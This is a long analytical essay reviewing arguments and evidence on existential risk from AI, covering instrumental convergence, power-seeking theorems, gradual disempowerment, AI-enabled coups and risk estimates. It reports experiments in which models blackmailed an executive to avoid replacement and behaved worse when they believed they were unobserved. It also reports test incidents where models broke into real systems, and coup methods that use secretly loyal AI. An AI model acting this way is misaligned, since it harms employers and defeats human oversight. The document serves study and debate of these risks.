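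The library system behaves badly only because it has no goal besides the catalogue. Suppose it also had an aversion to disobeying the staff, which lowered the value of any disobedient plan by 0.14, about a seventh of the catalogue's value. The third plan would then be worth 0.85, slightly less than the 0.855 for working as told, so the system would leave the switch alone. The practical question is whether developers can reliably give a system a strong enough aversion to disobedience.

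### From possible to likely

Bostrom notes that orthogonality is only about what is logically possible and doesn't imply that giving a superintelligence any particular goal would be easy. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for defending this modest claim and then using it as if it showed that hostile AI was likely. The criticism is fair, since hostile AI could be possible without being likely.

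Bostrom expected bad goals partly because he thought it would probably be technically easier to build a superintelligence that valued only the digits of pi than one that valued human welfare. This was plausible if programmers would have to write the goal out in code. But companies now start by training models on enormous amounts of human writing, and it isn't obvious that a single-minded goal is the easiest kind to produce that way.

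Instrumental convergence could fill the gap, because if nearly every goal led to a struggle for power, a system's particular goal would hardly matter. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, replies that the thesis conflates three increasingly strong claims: that power is useful for many goals, that many agents would pursue it, and that many would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control. The survival argument needs the third claim. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without destroying every competitor, perhaps because they care at least a little about the welfare of people elsewhere.

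A dislike of disobedience protects people only if the system wouldn't gain too much by disobeying. If the library system wanted to catalogue as many photographs as possible, and seizing the world's computers would let it catalogue a thousand times as many, the gain could easily outweigh a fixed penalty of 0.14 for disobedience. Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping". He accepts that it would be dangerous, but thinks nobody has shown that developers are likely to build and release agents like this.

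Bostrom expects unlimited resource gathering mainly from a superintelligence without serious rivals, and says that competition between agents of similar power complicates the reasoning in ways we don't fully understand. His prediction about behaviour therefore depends partly on whether a fast takeoff would give one system a lead that no other could challenge.

### Whether one kind of intelligence is enough

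Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the argument fails before anyone gets to probabilities. They set it out roughly like this:

1. People could realistically build superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. An AI could have any goal, however intelligent it was.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI is an existential risk to humanity.

They accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In the first it means general intelligence, like that of humans but greater. In the second it means instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If the word changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

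Müller and Cannon argue that using one meaning of intelligence throughout doesn't fix the argument. If it means general intelligence, the second premise is doubtful, because people can revise their goals on ethical grounds and a being with far more general intelligence should be able to do so too. If it means instrumental intelligence, the first premise is doubtful instead. A program can be unbeatable at Go and know nothing of the world beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise, for example, that it can't win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon ask why a system that could realise this could never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go.

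Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that the system could consider whether another goal would be better and still reject it, because the only standard it has for judging goals is its present one. A machine with the goal of making paperclips would evaluate switching to preserving ecosystems by whether the switch would lead to more paperclips, and so would usually keep its goal.

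Häggström describes an exception in which a machine that values paperclips changes its goal for the sake of paperclips. A stronger machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and offers a permanent heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agrees. The first machine's reasoning is still instrumental, so Häggström concludes that both premises can use the instrumental sense.

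He admits that his reply assumes a machine can have a fixed final goal. This would be false if three disputed views in moral philosophy were all correct: that there are objective moral truths, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that knowing them compels an agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Even if all three views were correct, people would be safe only if the moral truth favoured keeping them alive. Bostrom considered the possibility that it would instead require turning all matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram.

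Häggström has the stronger argument about validity. A system needs broad knowledge of the world to plan around an off switch, but it doesn't need a new final goal. Müller and Cannon's observation about people is still useful evidence. The only generally intelligent beings we know have many goals and sometimes revise them, and models trained on human writing may turn out more like people than like a single-minded Go player. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental system could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, and they don't conclude that AI is safe.

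Häggström's account of why a machine would keep its goals is also disputed. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward and Jen Semler argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has that goal to fail at. If they are right, a badly designed machine might abandon its goals, but a well-designed one might also abandon the goals its makers gave it.

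### Two attempts to measure the pull

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow tries to work out how much of instrumental convergence holds when we assume nothing about an agent's goals. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each way the world could turn out a number for how well it satisfies Sia's desires. Gallow draws these numbers at random, independently and with the same average, and asks what a rational Sia would choose.

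A system with randomly chosen desires is equally likely to prefer either of two options, even if one is seizing the world's computers and the other is dancing. Gallow finds three biases, which appear only when the system has more than two options or makes a series of choices.

Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. An option's value is the probability-weighted average of its possible outcomes' values, and averaging many random numbers pulls the result towards the middle. If the value of a guaranteed outcome has a spread of σ, the value of an option with ten equally likely outcomes has a spread of σ/√10, about a third as large. The guaranteed option is therefore more often the best available, and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In one of Gallow's illustrations, Sia picks the three options with probabilities of 38%, 33% and 29%.

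She also tends to keep her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that guarantees she will take the first prize. She changes them only if she values that outcome more than either of the outcomes she could get by keeping them. If her values for the three outcomes are random numbers from the same distribution, this happens a third of the time, so she keeps her desires two times out of three.

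The third bias is towards choices that lead to more choices. If Sia is offered ten different prizes, one a day, and must stop once she takes one, there is a 10% chance that the first is her favourite, so she waits on the first day 90% of the time.

A 90% chance is a considerable pull, but it doesn't necessarily pull Sia towards survival. Gallow imagines that she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if she lives. Playing opens up more choices, so if her desires are random, she is more likely to play. The same bias might steer her away from killing everyone, because other agents force decisions on her and without them she might face fewer. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. Even when Sia is more likely to do one thing than another, she may still be unlikely to do it.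 Someone asked to name a number up to a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but probably won't say either.

But random desires are a strange model of any system a company would build. Sia, Gallow's hypothetical agent, might love a world with 17 paperclips and hate one with 18, whereas someone who wants paperclips generally wants more of them, and more metal would help make them. Gallow's result is a strong objection to the claim that almost any conceivable goal leads to a grab for resources. It is a much weaker objection if the claim covers only the goals people might actually train a system to have, because more computers or money would help achieve many of those. Gallow sets aside the objection that training a system for a task makes it more likely to want to do that task, and he ends by calling for empirical work on what AI systems will want.

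Alexander Turner and colleagues reached a more worrying result in 2021, using a mathematical model in which an agent moves between states and collects rewards. According to Thorstad, they proved that states with more options give an agent more power under most reward functions. In a simplified case, switching the agent off puts it in one permanent state, while staying on lets it choose among three others and remain there. If four different rewards are assigned to these states in every possible order, the off state gets the highest reward in a quarter of the orders, so staying on is better in the other three-quarters. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

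One of Thorstad's three objections is that the theorem concerns agents avoiding shutdown. It would help explain why a machine already trying to disempower humanity would be hard to stop, but not why the machine would try to do so.

In his second objection, he imagines engineers replacing the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same counting implies that most agents would go there, so the danger would be easy to remove. A defender could reply that a clever agent would notice that Dreamland's states are much alike. But then the number of states was never a good guide to what an agent would do about shutdown.

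An agent acts on the rewards it has, not on shuffled versions of them, so the shuffling is informative only if training could just as easily have produced the shuffled versions. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), an earlier version of the argument, adds that a theorem that assumes almost nothing about designers can show, at most, that they need to use some judgement.

The Dreamland objection seems decisive against treating the count of possible goals as a probability, so showing that harmful goals are likely requires evidence about training. Turner and colleagues' theorem is still a useful warning that a designer can't assume an agent will be indifferent to its off switch.

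### Yudkowsky and Soares on training

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that many different goals could lead a model to behave well in training. Developers don't write goals into a model. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with evolution, which gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy. People later invented sweeteners that supply almost none. Similarly, a model might be helpful throughout training because helpfulness served a different goal, then stop being helpful once it had better ways to achieve that goal. In the book's online supplement, they add that current methods could produce an enormous variety of goals, which researchers would struggle to predict or shape.

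Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that developers have to get superintelligence right the first time. Engineers usually learn from failures, but they can't reach a space probe to fix it after launch. Similarly, developers can test their methods only on systems too weak to take over, and then have to rely on those methods with one strong enough to do so. The faster capability rises, the fewer systems of intermediate strength they have to learn from.

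Small examples of the first problem are easy to find. Thorstad describes an agent trained to open chests with keys. It learned to seek the keys themselves, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that this would grow into a catastrophe, because the agent was very simple and a model trained on nearly every area of human knowledge is much less likely to make such a mistake.

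Thorstad also tested an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer with this goal, then asked whether it would consider infecting everyone. It refused, on the grounds that its aim would be to save lives without causing unnecessary harm.

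This is good evidence that the model understands what people want. But Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to understand that too, and doubt that it would care. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is also a poor guide to what it will do during a long task.

El Louadi (2025) raised another objection in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, arguing in November 2025 that nobody had observed the predicted dangers of autonomous strategic awareness or lethal misalignment in any system. He argued that the flaws researchers had found were ordinary ones, such as invented facts, bias and flattery. He thought flattery was especially significant, because a model that tells users what they want to hear is too deferential, which is the opposite of coldly scheming.

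AI models' tendency to flatter users gives some support to both sides. Companies wanted helpful models, and training also taught them to flatter, which the companies didn't intend. Yudkowsky and Soares would expect this kind of result. But flattery isn't a bizarre or unrecognisable goal, and the companies could see the problem and work on it.

### How recent models have behaved

By the time El Louadi wrote, some experimental evidence of worse conduct existed. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) tested 16 models from several companies in fictional workplaces where they faced replacement or a conflict with their assigned goal. Models from every developer sometimes harmed their employer, for example by blackmailing an executive or leaking documents. The researchers had designed the scenarios to give the models few alternatives, and they knew of no such behaviour in real use. The experiment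 therefore shows what models could do under pressure but doesn't estimate how often they would do it in actual workplaces.

In one version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive 55% of the time when it concluded that the situation was real and under 7% of the time when it concluded that it was being tested. If models behave better when they think they are being tested, good test results are weaker evidence that they will behave well in real use.

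Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), explains that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

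The false information partly excuses this behaviour, since breaking into a simulated company harms nobody. But Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had seen evidence that their surroundings were real, discounted it, and recklessly continued their tasks. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases. That finding does not cover a separate case that UK government testers reported.

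These models were doing what their testers had asked, not pursuing a goal they had secretly acquired, but they gave too little weight to the chance that they were hurting someone. In terms of the library example, the 0.14 was too small. Thorstad calls an extreme form of this fault "catastrophic underweighting", in which an agent cares far too little about people losing control. The 2026 cases are much less extreme, but they weaken his suggestion that broad training and moral understanding will keep such faults small, because these models could have explained why breaking into a real company is wrong.

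The cases are also weak evidence for instrumental convergence. Anthropic's findings describe recklessness in pursuit of an assigned task, which is different from gathering resources for later or resisting shutdown. A superintelligence with the same fault could do enormous damage, but predicting that it would have the fault requires assuming that developers will fail to correct it first. The lack of concealment in these cases is little reason to predict that it wouldn't, because a much more capable system that hid its conduct well would leave less for investigators to find.

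Training does not reliably give models exactly the goals their developers intend, and this has led to real break-ins. Nobody has yet shown whether these errors grow into indifference to human survival or shrink as systems become more capable.

### What speed changes

Luuk breaks the route to a fast catastrophe into six conditions, which separate how quickly a system gains the knowledge and control to cause one from whether it then misuses them. This separation is right because a faster rise in capability doesn't by itself make a system's goals worse. Whether a machine became superintelligent overnight or over thirty years, it would be dangerous if it didn't care enough about people, and needn't want to harm them if it did.

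Faster gains in capability leave less time to correct faults. Suppose a company needs two months to notice a fault like the one Anthropic found, work out its cause and retrain its models. If capability doubles every year, the newest systems are about 12% more capable by the time the repair is ready. If it doubles every month, they are four times as capable, and a repair designed for the old systems may not work on them.

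## Existential harm without a sudden gain

Slower progress would give companies more time to repair faults in their systems, but it might not prevent a catastrophe. Some researchers think AI could permanently ruin humanity's future through changes that take years or decades, without an intelligence explosion or a machine that outwits everyone. If they are right, someone could reject the first step of the survival argument and still believe that survival is at stake.

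### Disruptions that add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) calls the usual picture "decisive" risk, in which an abrupt event, such as a misaligned superintelligence seizing the world's resources, ends humanity or its prospects. In "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions gradually weaken society until a shock it could once have absorbed causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh compares this with climate change, where each emission does little harm but the total harm may be irreversible.

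Her main example is a scenario set in 2040 that she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% own over 70% of the world's wealth. Forged videos are so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate. An AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts crash financial markets that AI had already made unstable. Years of disinformation have left people too distrustful and divided to restore order. Governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

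The 2040 scenario doesn't require superintelligence. Its weak point is the claim that the collapse would be permanent. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that earlier civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is much more interconnected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. The pandemic is good evidence that a local crisis can spread everywhere, but not that the world couldn't recover from one. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that anyone arguing that humanity would go extinct has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail among people who live far apart and in very different circumstances, which the 2040 scenario doesn't do.

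Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, adds that feedback in such scenarios only makes things worse, whereas real societies notice damage and respond to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI causes ten serious disruptions a year and institutions repair eight. After ten years, twenty remain unrepaired. If AI causes twenty a year and institutions still repair eight, the backlog reaches twenty in 20 months. A rapid capability gain could bring society to the same weakened state much sooner. Without a rapid gain, the backlog still grows, but people have ten years to notice it, and they can stop the growth by repairing two more disruptions a year.

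### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a route to existential harm that doesn't involve a collapse. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people deliberately steer them by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work and thought to run. They think the second reason is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society that runs without human work and thought.

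Suppose AI can do nearly every job better and more cheaply than people. Companies replace their staff because competitors that automate would otherwise undercut them, and governments automate because rival governments are doing it. Students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear, which gives employers even less reason to hire people. This could happen without any AI system seeking power or disobeying anyone.

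In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and about 60% of national income goes to labour. Businesses make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. Kulveit and colleagues see two possible outcomes if those wages disappear. In "relative disempowerment", people stay comfortable but lose influence. If the economy grew tenfold while consumer spending only doubled, people would be twice as rich, but their share of the economy would fall from 70% to 14%, and most production could serve purposes unrelated to them. In "absolute disempowerment", AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

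States also depend on their citizens, who pay taxes, serve as soldiers and mostly obey the law without being forced to. Kulveit and colleagues point to "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and can more easily ignore their people. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would be in a similar position. If it also had automated police and weapons, it would have little reason to fear a mutiny or a revolution.

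The argument about culture is less familiar. In the past, when an ideology badly harmed its followers, their communities tended to fail and the ideology disappeared with them. If AI systems can create and spread ideas among themselves, a destructive ideology could survive without healthy human followers.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that if a state tried to correct a failing economy by, for example, paying everyone a basic income, people would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. AI companies could also use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, so a loss of influence in one area could lead to losses in the others. The end point is a world in which people can't meaningfully command resources or affect what happens, and perhaps can't keep themselves alive.

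Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes the most damaging objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He argues that even if wages disappear, humans who own the machines will receive the income, and governments can tax anything the AI systems earn for themselves. He expects wealth to become extremely concentrated but doubts that the people at the top would lose control as well. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so the people who run them could agree to limit their competition, and truthful AI advisers would warn them if they were about to lose power. Davidson guesses that extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each ten times more likely than well-aligned AI leaving all humans powerless.

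Ownership may be less secure than he assumes, because property rights are only as strong as the state that enforces them. People can also keep formal authority after losing real power. British officials collect taxes in the king's name, but he has no say in how the government spends the money. Still, English kings noticed that they were losing power, since Parliament fought a civil war against Charles I and executed him.

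Jedlička likewise thinks Kulveit and colleagues make the public too passive. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protection from AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds and under different rules, which makes a loss of control everywhere at once less likely. Public resistance makes a smooth decline hard to believe, but it might not succeed. The direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived, and Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolt much harder.

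Resistance is harder when AI progresses quickly. If a trade disappears over forty years, most of its workers can retire from it and their union can bargain while employers still need its members, but if it disappears over four, the union loses its leverage almost immediately. Kulveit and colleagues add that with faster progress, regulators would fall further behind and people would have less time to learn which new kinds of AI-made content harm them. Under slow progress, the incentives to replace people are the same, but people have more time to change them while their votes and labour still matter.

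### A small group that needs nobody's help

Davidson thinks gradual disempowerment is more likely to leave a few people with the power that everyone else has lost. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how such a group might take power deliberately, using AI that surpasses top experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects would be best placed to use it for a coup, even in established democracies.

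Today, even dictators need soldiers to fight and officials to govern, and any of them can refuse. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers, each with an independent 1% chance of refusing. The chance that nobody refuses is about 0.004%. If 1,000 copies of one AI model replace the officers, the copies will probably all make the same choice, in which case the chance that nobody refuses is 99%. Real officers influence one another, and a coup can survive some refusals, but the example shows how much protection people lose when a single system replaces many people who decide separately.

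Davidson and colleagues describe several ways to get that obedience. A leader could openly make an AI workforce loyal to him personally. Someone who helps build a system could give it a secret loyalty that would be hard to detect, even after the system had spread through an army. A few officials or executives could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready to act. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Davidson also discusses private groups that build their own automated armed forces, and elected leaders who use AI to dismantle the checks on their power.

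Most coups would not be existential catastrophes, because the resulting regime would be neither worldwide nor permanent. Past dictatorships have ended when the ruler died, the army changed sides or another country won a war. Loyal AI forces could prevent the army from changing sides and might keep enforcing the ruler's wishes after his death. Defeat by another country would remain possible unless the regime had already overpowered every rival.

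This route therefore depends on speed more than the other two do. Secret access to better systems is worth less if rivals will have equally good ones in three months. A rapid gain could widen the gap between the people who control the best systems and the courts, legislators and competitors who are supposed to restrain them. Even without a rapid gain, an elected leader could replace soldiers and officials with loyal AI over ten years and stay in office for life. This could realistically produce a lasting national dictatorship, but it's much harder to see how it would lead to permanent control of the world.

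### Thorstad's three difficulties

Thorstad approves of attempts to argue that AI poses an existential risk without relying on an intelligence explosion, but he thinks they face three difficulties that Bostrom and Yudkowsky's argument avoids.

If powerful AI emerges slowly, rival projects can catch up, and people have time to learn about the systems and respond. This seriously weakens the claim that one company, machine or group of plotters would take over the world. It weakens the case for gradual disempowerment much less, because that process doesn't need a single winner and competition itself pushes people out. Rendall and colleagues also warn that states competing to build superintelligence may neglect safety or go to war. More rivals therefore don't necessarily make the world safer, though more time to respond still helps.

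**AI threatens human survival without a sudden gain only if weaker systems can cause an existential catastrophe.** Without a superintelligence that can do almost anything, someone has to explain how skills such as hacking, making money and influencing people could destroy humanity or permanently limit its future. Thorstad notes a growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short of an existential catastrophe.

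In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales considers how AI systems could become more numerous than people and run much of the economy and the armed forces, so that they would already hold a great deal of power before trying to seize more. He distinguishes between several losses that might follow, in which AI systems control people illegitimately, prevent them from building good lives, or take away humanity's influence over the course of civilisation. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require AI to become extremely powerful, and that the case for expecting this is speculative.

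Gradual disempowerment also requires very capable AI, since the systems have to replace people in nearly every role. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with the standard takeover story and closely resembles a slow takeoff. The argument therefore still requires a very large increase in capability, though not a sudden one. Thorstad's second difficulty remains the hardest to answer, particularly for Kasirzadeh, who has to explain why recovery would be impossible in a scenario with less powerful systems.

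**Distant threats are less urgent.** Safety methods designed for today's AI may be useless for later kinds, just as methods designed for the rule-based programs of earlier decades might be useless now. Future generations may also be richer and better informed, and have fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

Short forecasts weaken this difficulty considerably. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts estimated a 50% chance that AI would be able to outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. They also report that many people now expect human-level AI within a decade. Some of the AI Futures Project's routes to a superhuman AI researcher by 2027 or 2028 don't rely on further speed-up from automation. A threat can therefore be near even without an intelligence explosion. But the forecasts may be wrong, and even if they are right, disempowerment could take decades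 after such systems arrive.

Davidson gives another reason to wait. A gradual problem would become easier to understand as it developed, and people would have better AI to help them solve it. This is a good argument against designing detailed technical solutions now, but it is weaker when the problem takes away people's ability to respond. If workers wait until employers no longer need them, they can't use a strike to demand a share of the profits. People also don't need to know how future AI will work to protect the right to strike, or to make sure public offices can still function without a particular AI system.

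### Where present harms come in

AI could cause existential harm slowly by disrupting work, concentrating power and weakening institutions, all of which people who take the present-harms approach already study. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025), a classification of AI dangers, includes gradual loss of control as a separate pathway. In its example, AI displaces workers until people can't afford to meet their basic needs. The paper proposes managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met, which calls for expertise in labour and welfare policy as much as in machine learning.

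Suppose a city replaces the staff of its benefits office with an AI system. Someone studying present harms would ask whether the system wrongly refuses claims and whether applicants can appeal. Someone worried about gradual disempowerment would also ask whether the city could still run the office without the system, and whether anyone has the power to remove it. Both would need to examine many of the same records and interview many of the same people.

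Kasirzadeh concludes that a sharp division between social and existential risks is a mistake, and she wants safety researchers to give as much attention to compounding social harms as to superintelligence. But she accepts that not every social harm has existential implications. The hospital software that underrates how ill black patients are would still be unjust if it had no effect on humanity's long-term future. The slow routes to existential harm give people concerned with survival a reason to value work on present harms, but that isn't the only reason to do it.

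### Whether the word still means anything

Critics object that if every deepfake or lost job counts as "existential" because it might contribute to a collapse, the word no longer distinguishes permanent ruin from disasters that people can recover from. In a passage that Kasirzadeh quotes, Toby Ord reserves "catastrophe" for "a single decisive event" and excludes groups of events that are bad only in total.

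Ord's restriction seems too narrow, because a loss can be total and permanent even if nobody can say when it happened. Bostrom's classification includes gradual endings. But the objection is right about the harms that come before such a loss. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as existential only if humanity permanently loses meaningful influence over its future and has no realistic way to get it back. Handing decisions to AI doesn't meet that standard while people can still replace the system or change the rules.

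*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) shows that people can take slow harms seriously without calling them existential. It argues that risks that build up through repeated everyday use of AI also deserve sustained attention, though it treats them as separate from existential threats. A city that can't run its benefits office without one company's software has a serious problem, whether or not that dependence could contribute to the end of human control.

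## From a chance of catastrophe to a claim on priorities

A government or foundation that wants to prevent a harm has to ask how likely it is and what else the same effort could achieve, whether or not the harm counts as "existential". Nobody can estimate the likelihood of an AI catastrophe by counting past ones, so the published figures come from people who divide the route to catastrophe into steps and guess the chance of each, or from surveys in which researchers give a single number.

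### Carlsmith's six estimates

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, made the best-known step-by-step estimate. It concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power. These systems also make and carry out plans, and they understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. He gives each claim below a probability of being true by 2070, assuming the claims above it are true.

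| Claim | Estimate |
|---|---|
| People can build APS systems at a feasible cost | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
| Safe APS systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some APS systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% |
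| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for catastrophes that don't fit all six claims.

He expects it to be very hard to build a useful system that would never seek power. But developers only need one that behaves well in the situations it actually encounters. He finds it much harder to judge how difficult that would be, so his third estimate is only 40%.

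The fourth is higher because he expects people to take risks with useful systems. He imagines scientists engineering chimpanzees much cleverer than humans and keeping them in a laboratory, where they solve problems in return for food and entertainment. If a pandemic began and the chimps could quickly design a vaccine, people would face strong pressure to let them. Politicians and companies that refused the chimps' help would lose to those that accepted it, and the chimps would gradually get more opportunities to take power.

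A rapid capability gain would raise four of the six estimates. APS systems would be more likely to arrive by any given date, and developers would have less time to learn how to make them safe. Carlsmith doubts that the trillion-dollar disaster would happen, partly because he expects smaller failures to come first and serve as warnings. A rapid gain would leave time for fewer of them. He also says that such a disaster need not grow into permanent disempowerment, "especially in slower take-off scenarios". If speed raised the third estimate to 50%, the fourth to 80% and the fifth to 60%, all invented numbers, the product would rise from 5% to 12%, or to 18% for someone certain that people will be able to build APS systems by 2070.

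### Too many steps, or no basis at all

Yudkowsky has criticised estimates like this for what he calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". Careful people seldom give any claim more than a 90% chance, so almost any prediction will look unlikely once someone divides it into enough claims. Six claims at 90% each give a joint probability of 53%, and twelve give 28%. Pinker's six conditions for extinction are open to the same criticism.

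Carlsmith recognises the problem and adds two more. People find it hard to imagine how much they would have learned if the earlier claims had come true. If AI had already done a trillion dollars of damage, we would know that the systems were powerful and that earlier warnings had failed, so further disaster should seem more likely than it does now. The conclusion can also be true when one of the claims is false, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound.

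His defence is that an argument with fewer steps can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also restated his argument with fewer premises, and in terms of things going well instead of badly. But he adjusted his probabilities to agree across the versions, so the exercise shows only that his views are consistent. He had raised his estimate to more than 10% by May 2022, about a year after he first published the 5% figure.

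Other critics object to giving such numbers at all. In September 2026, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns, Anthropic's head of alignment science wrote that AI could kill all humans and that he personally thought the chance was over 10% within a decade (CBS News, 2026, *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*). Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that the figure lends the claim authority by sounding scientific, but has no data behind it.

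Shendruk is right about the data. An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire because many houses have burned down, but there is no comparable record for AI catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from less than 0.01%, from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The estimates differ partly because people use "doom" to mean different things. Even one person's answers can vary widely. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's AI, as suggesting a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within 20 years and, on another occasion, an existential threat of more than 50%.

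A lack of data doesn't justify treating the risk as zero. A government that leaves AI unregulated because nobody can estimate the risk is acting as if the risk were low. Carlsmith says people should hold his numbers "very lightly", but he offers them because a phrase like "significant risk" is even harder to disagree with productively. Such estimates are most useful for checking whether a decision would change anywhere within the plausible range. If a measure is worth taking whether the risk is 1% or 20%, a government can adopt it without first settling on a number.

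New evidence could also narrow the range. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning behind 209 conclusions about existential risk from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. Optimists and pessimists differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for example, both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from failures. Podcast guests are an unusual sample, and speakers often leave their values unstated, but most of this disagreement seems to be about the first four steps of the survival argument, which are the steps that evidence can test.

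### What researchers answer when asked

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. For the 2023 round, it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them took part. The group's *FAQ* about its methods gives the response rate as 15%. In one version of the main question, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among the 1,321 people who answered it. The mean is much higher because a minority gave very high probabilities.

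The median answer was 5% or 10% for the other versions of the question, one of which set a limit of a hundred years. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, according to Grace and Sandkühler, who led the published analysis.

Only 15% of those invited took part, and worried researchers might have been keener to answer. But the invitation mentioned only the future of AI progress, and the median was also 5% among people who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is good evidence that committed campaigners didn't produce the result. It also suggests that many respondents had no special knowledge of the question, and some may have written 5% to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it out". Samples that people choose to join can give very different results. Before the Harvard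 event described in *Views on AI Existential Risk*, the audience's mean answer to a similar question was 50.5%.

A team at University College London drew a less alarming conclusion from a survey of over 4,000 researchers. Karanam summarises the survey in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* as suggesting that they are not. AI Impacts puts the survey's response rate at 4%. Both results could be right, since a researcher can give extinction a 5% chance and still worry more about misinformation.

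All these answers are now dated. An earlier survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found that experts put even odds on high-level machine intelligence by 2040 to 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. AI experts had expected slower progress, and "superforecasters", who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most. Faster progress than expected is a reason to raise Carlsmith's first estimate, but it doesn't show that these forecasters also underestimated how dangerous AI would be.

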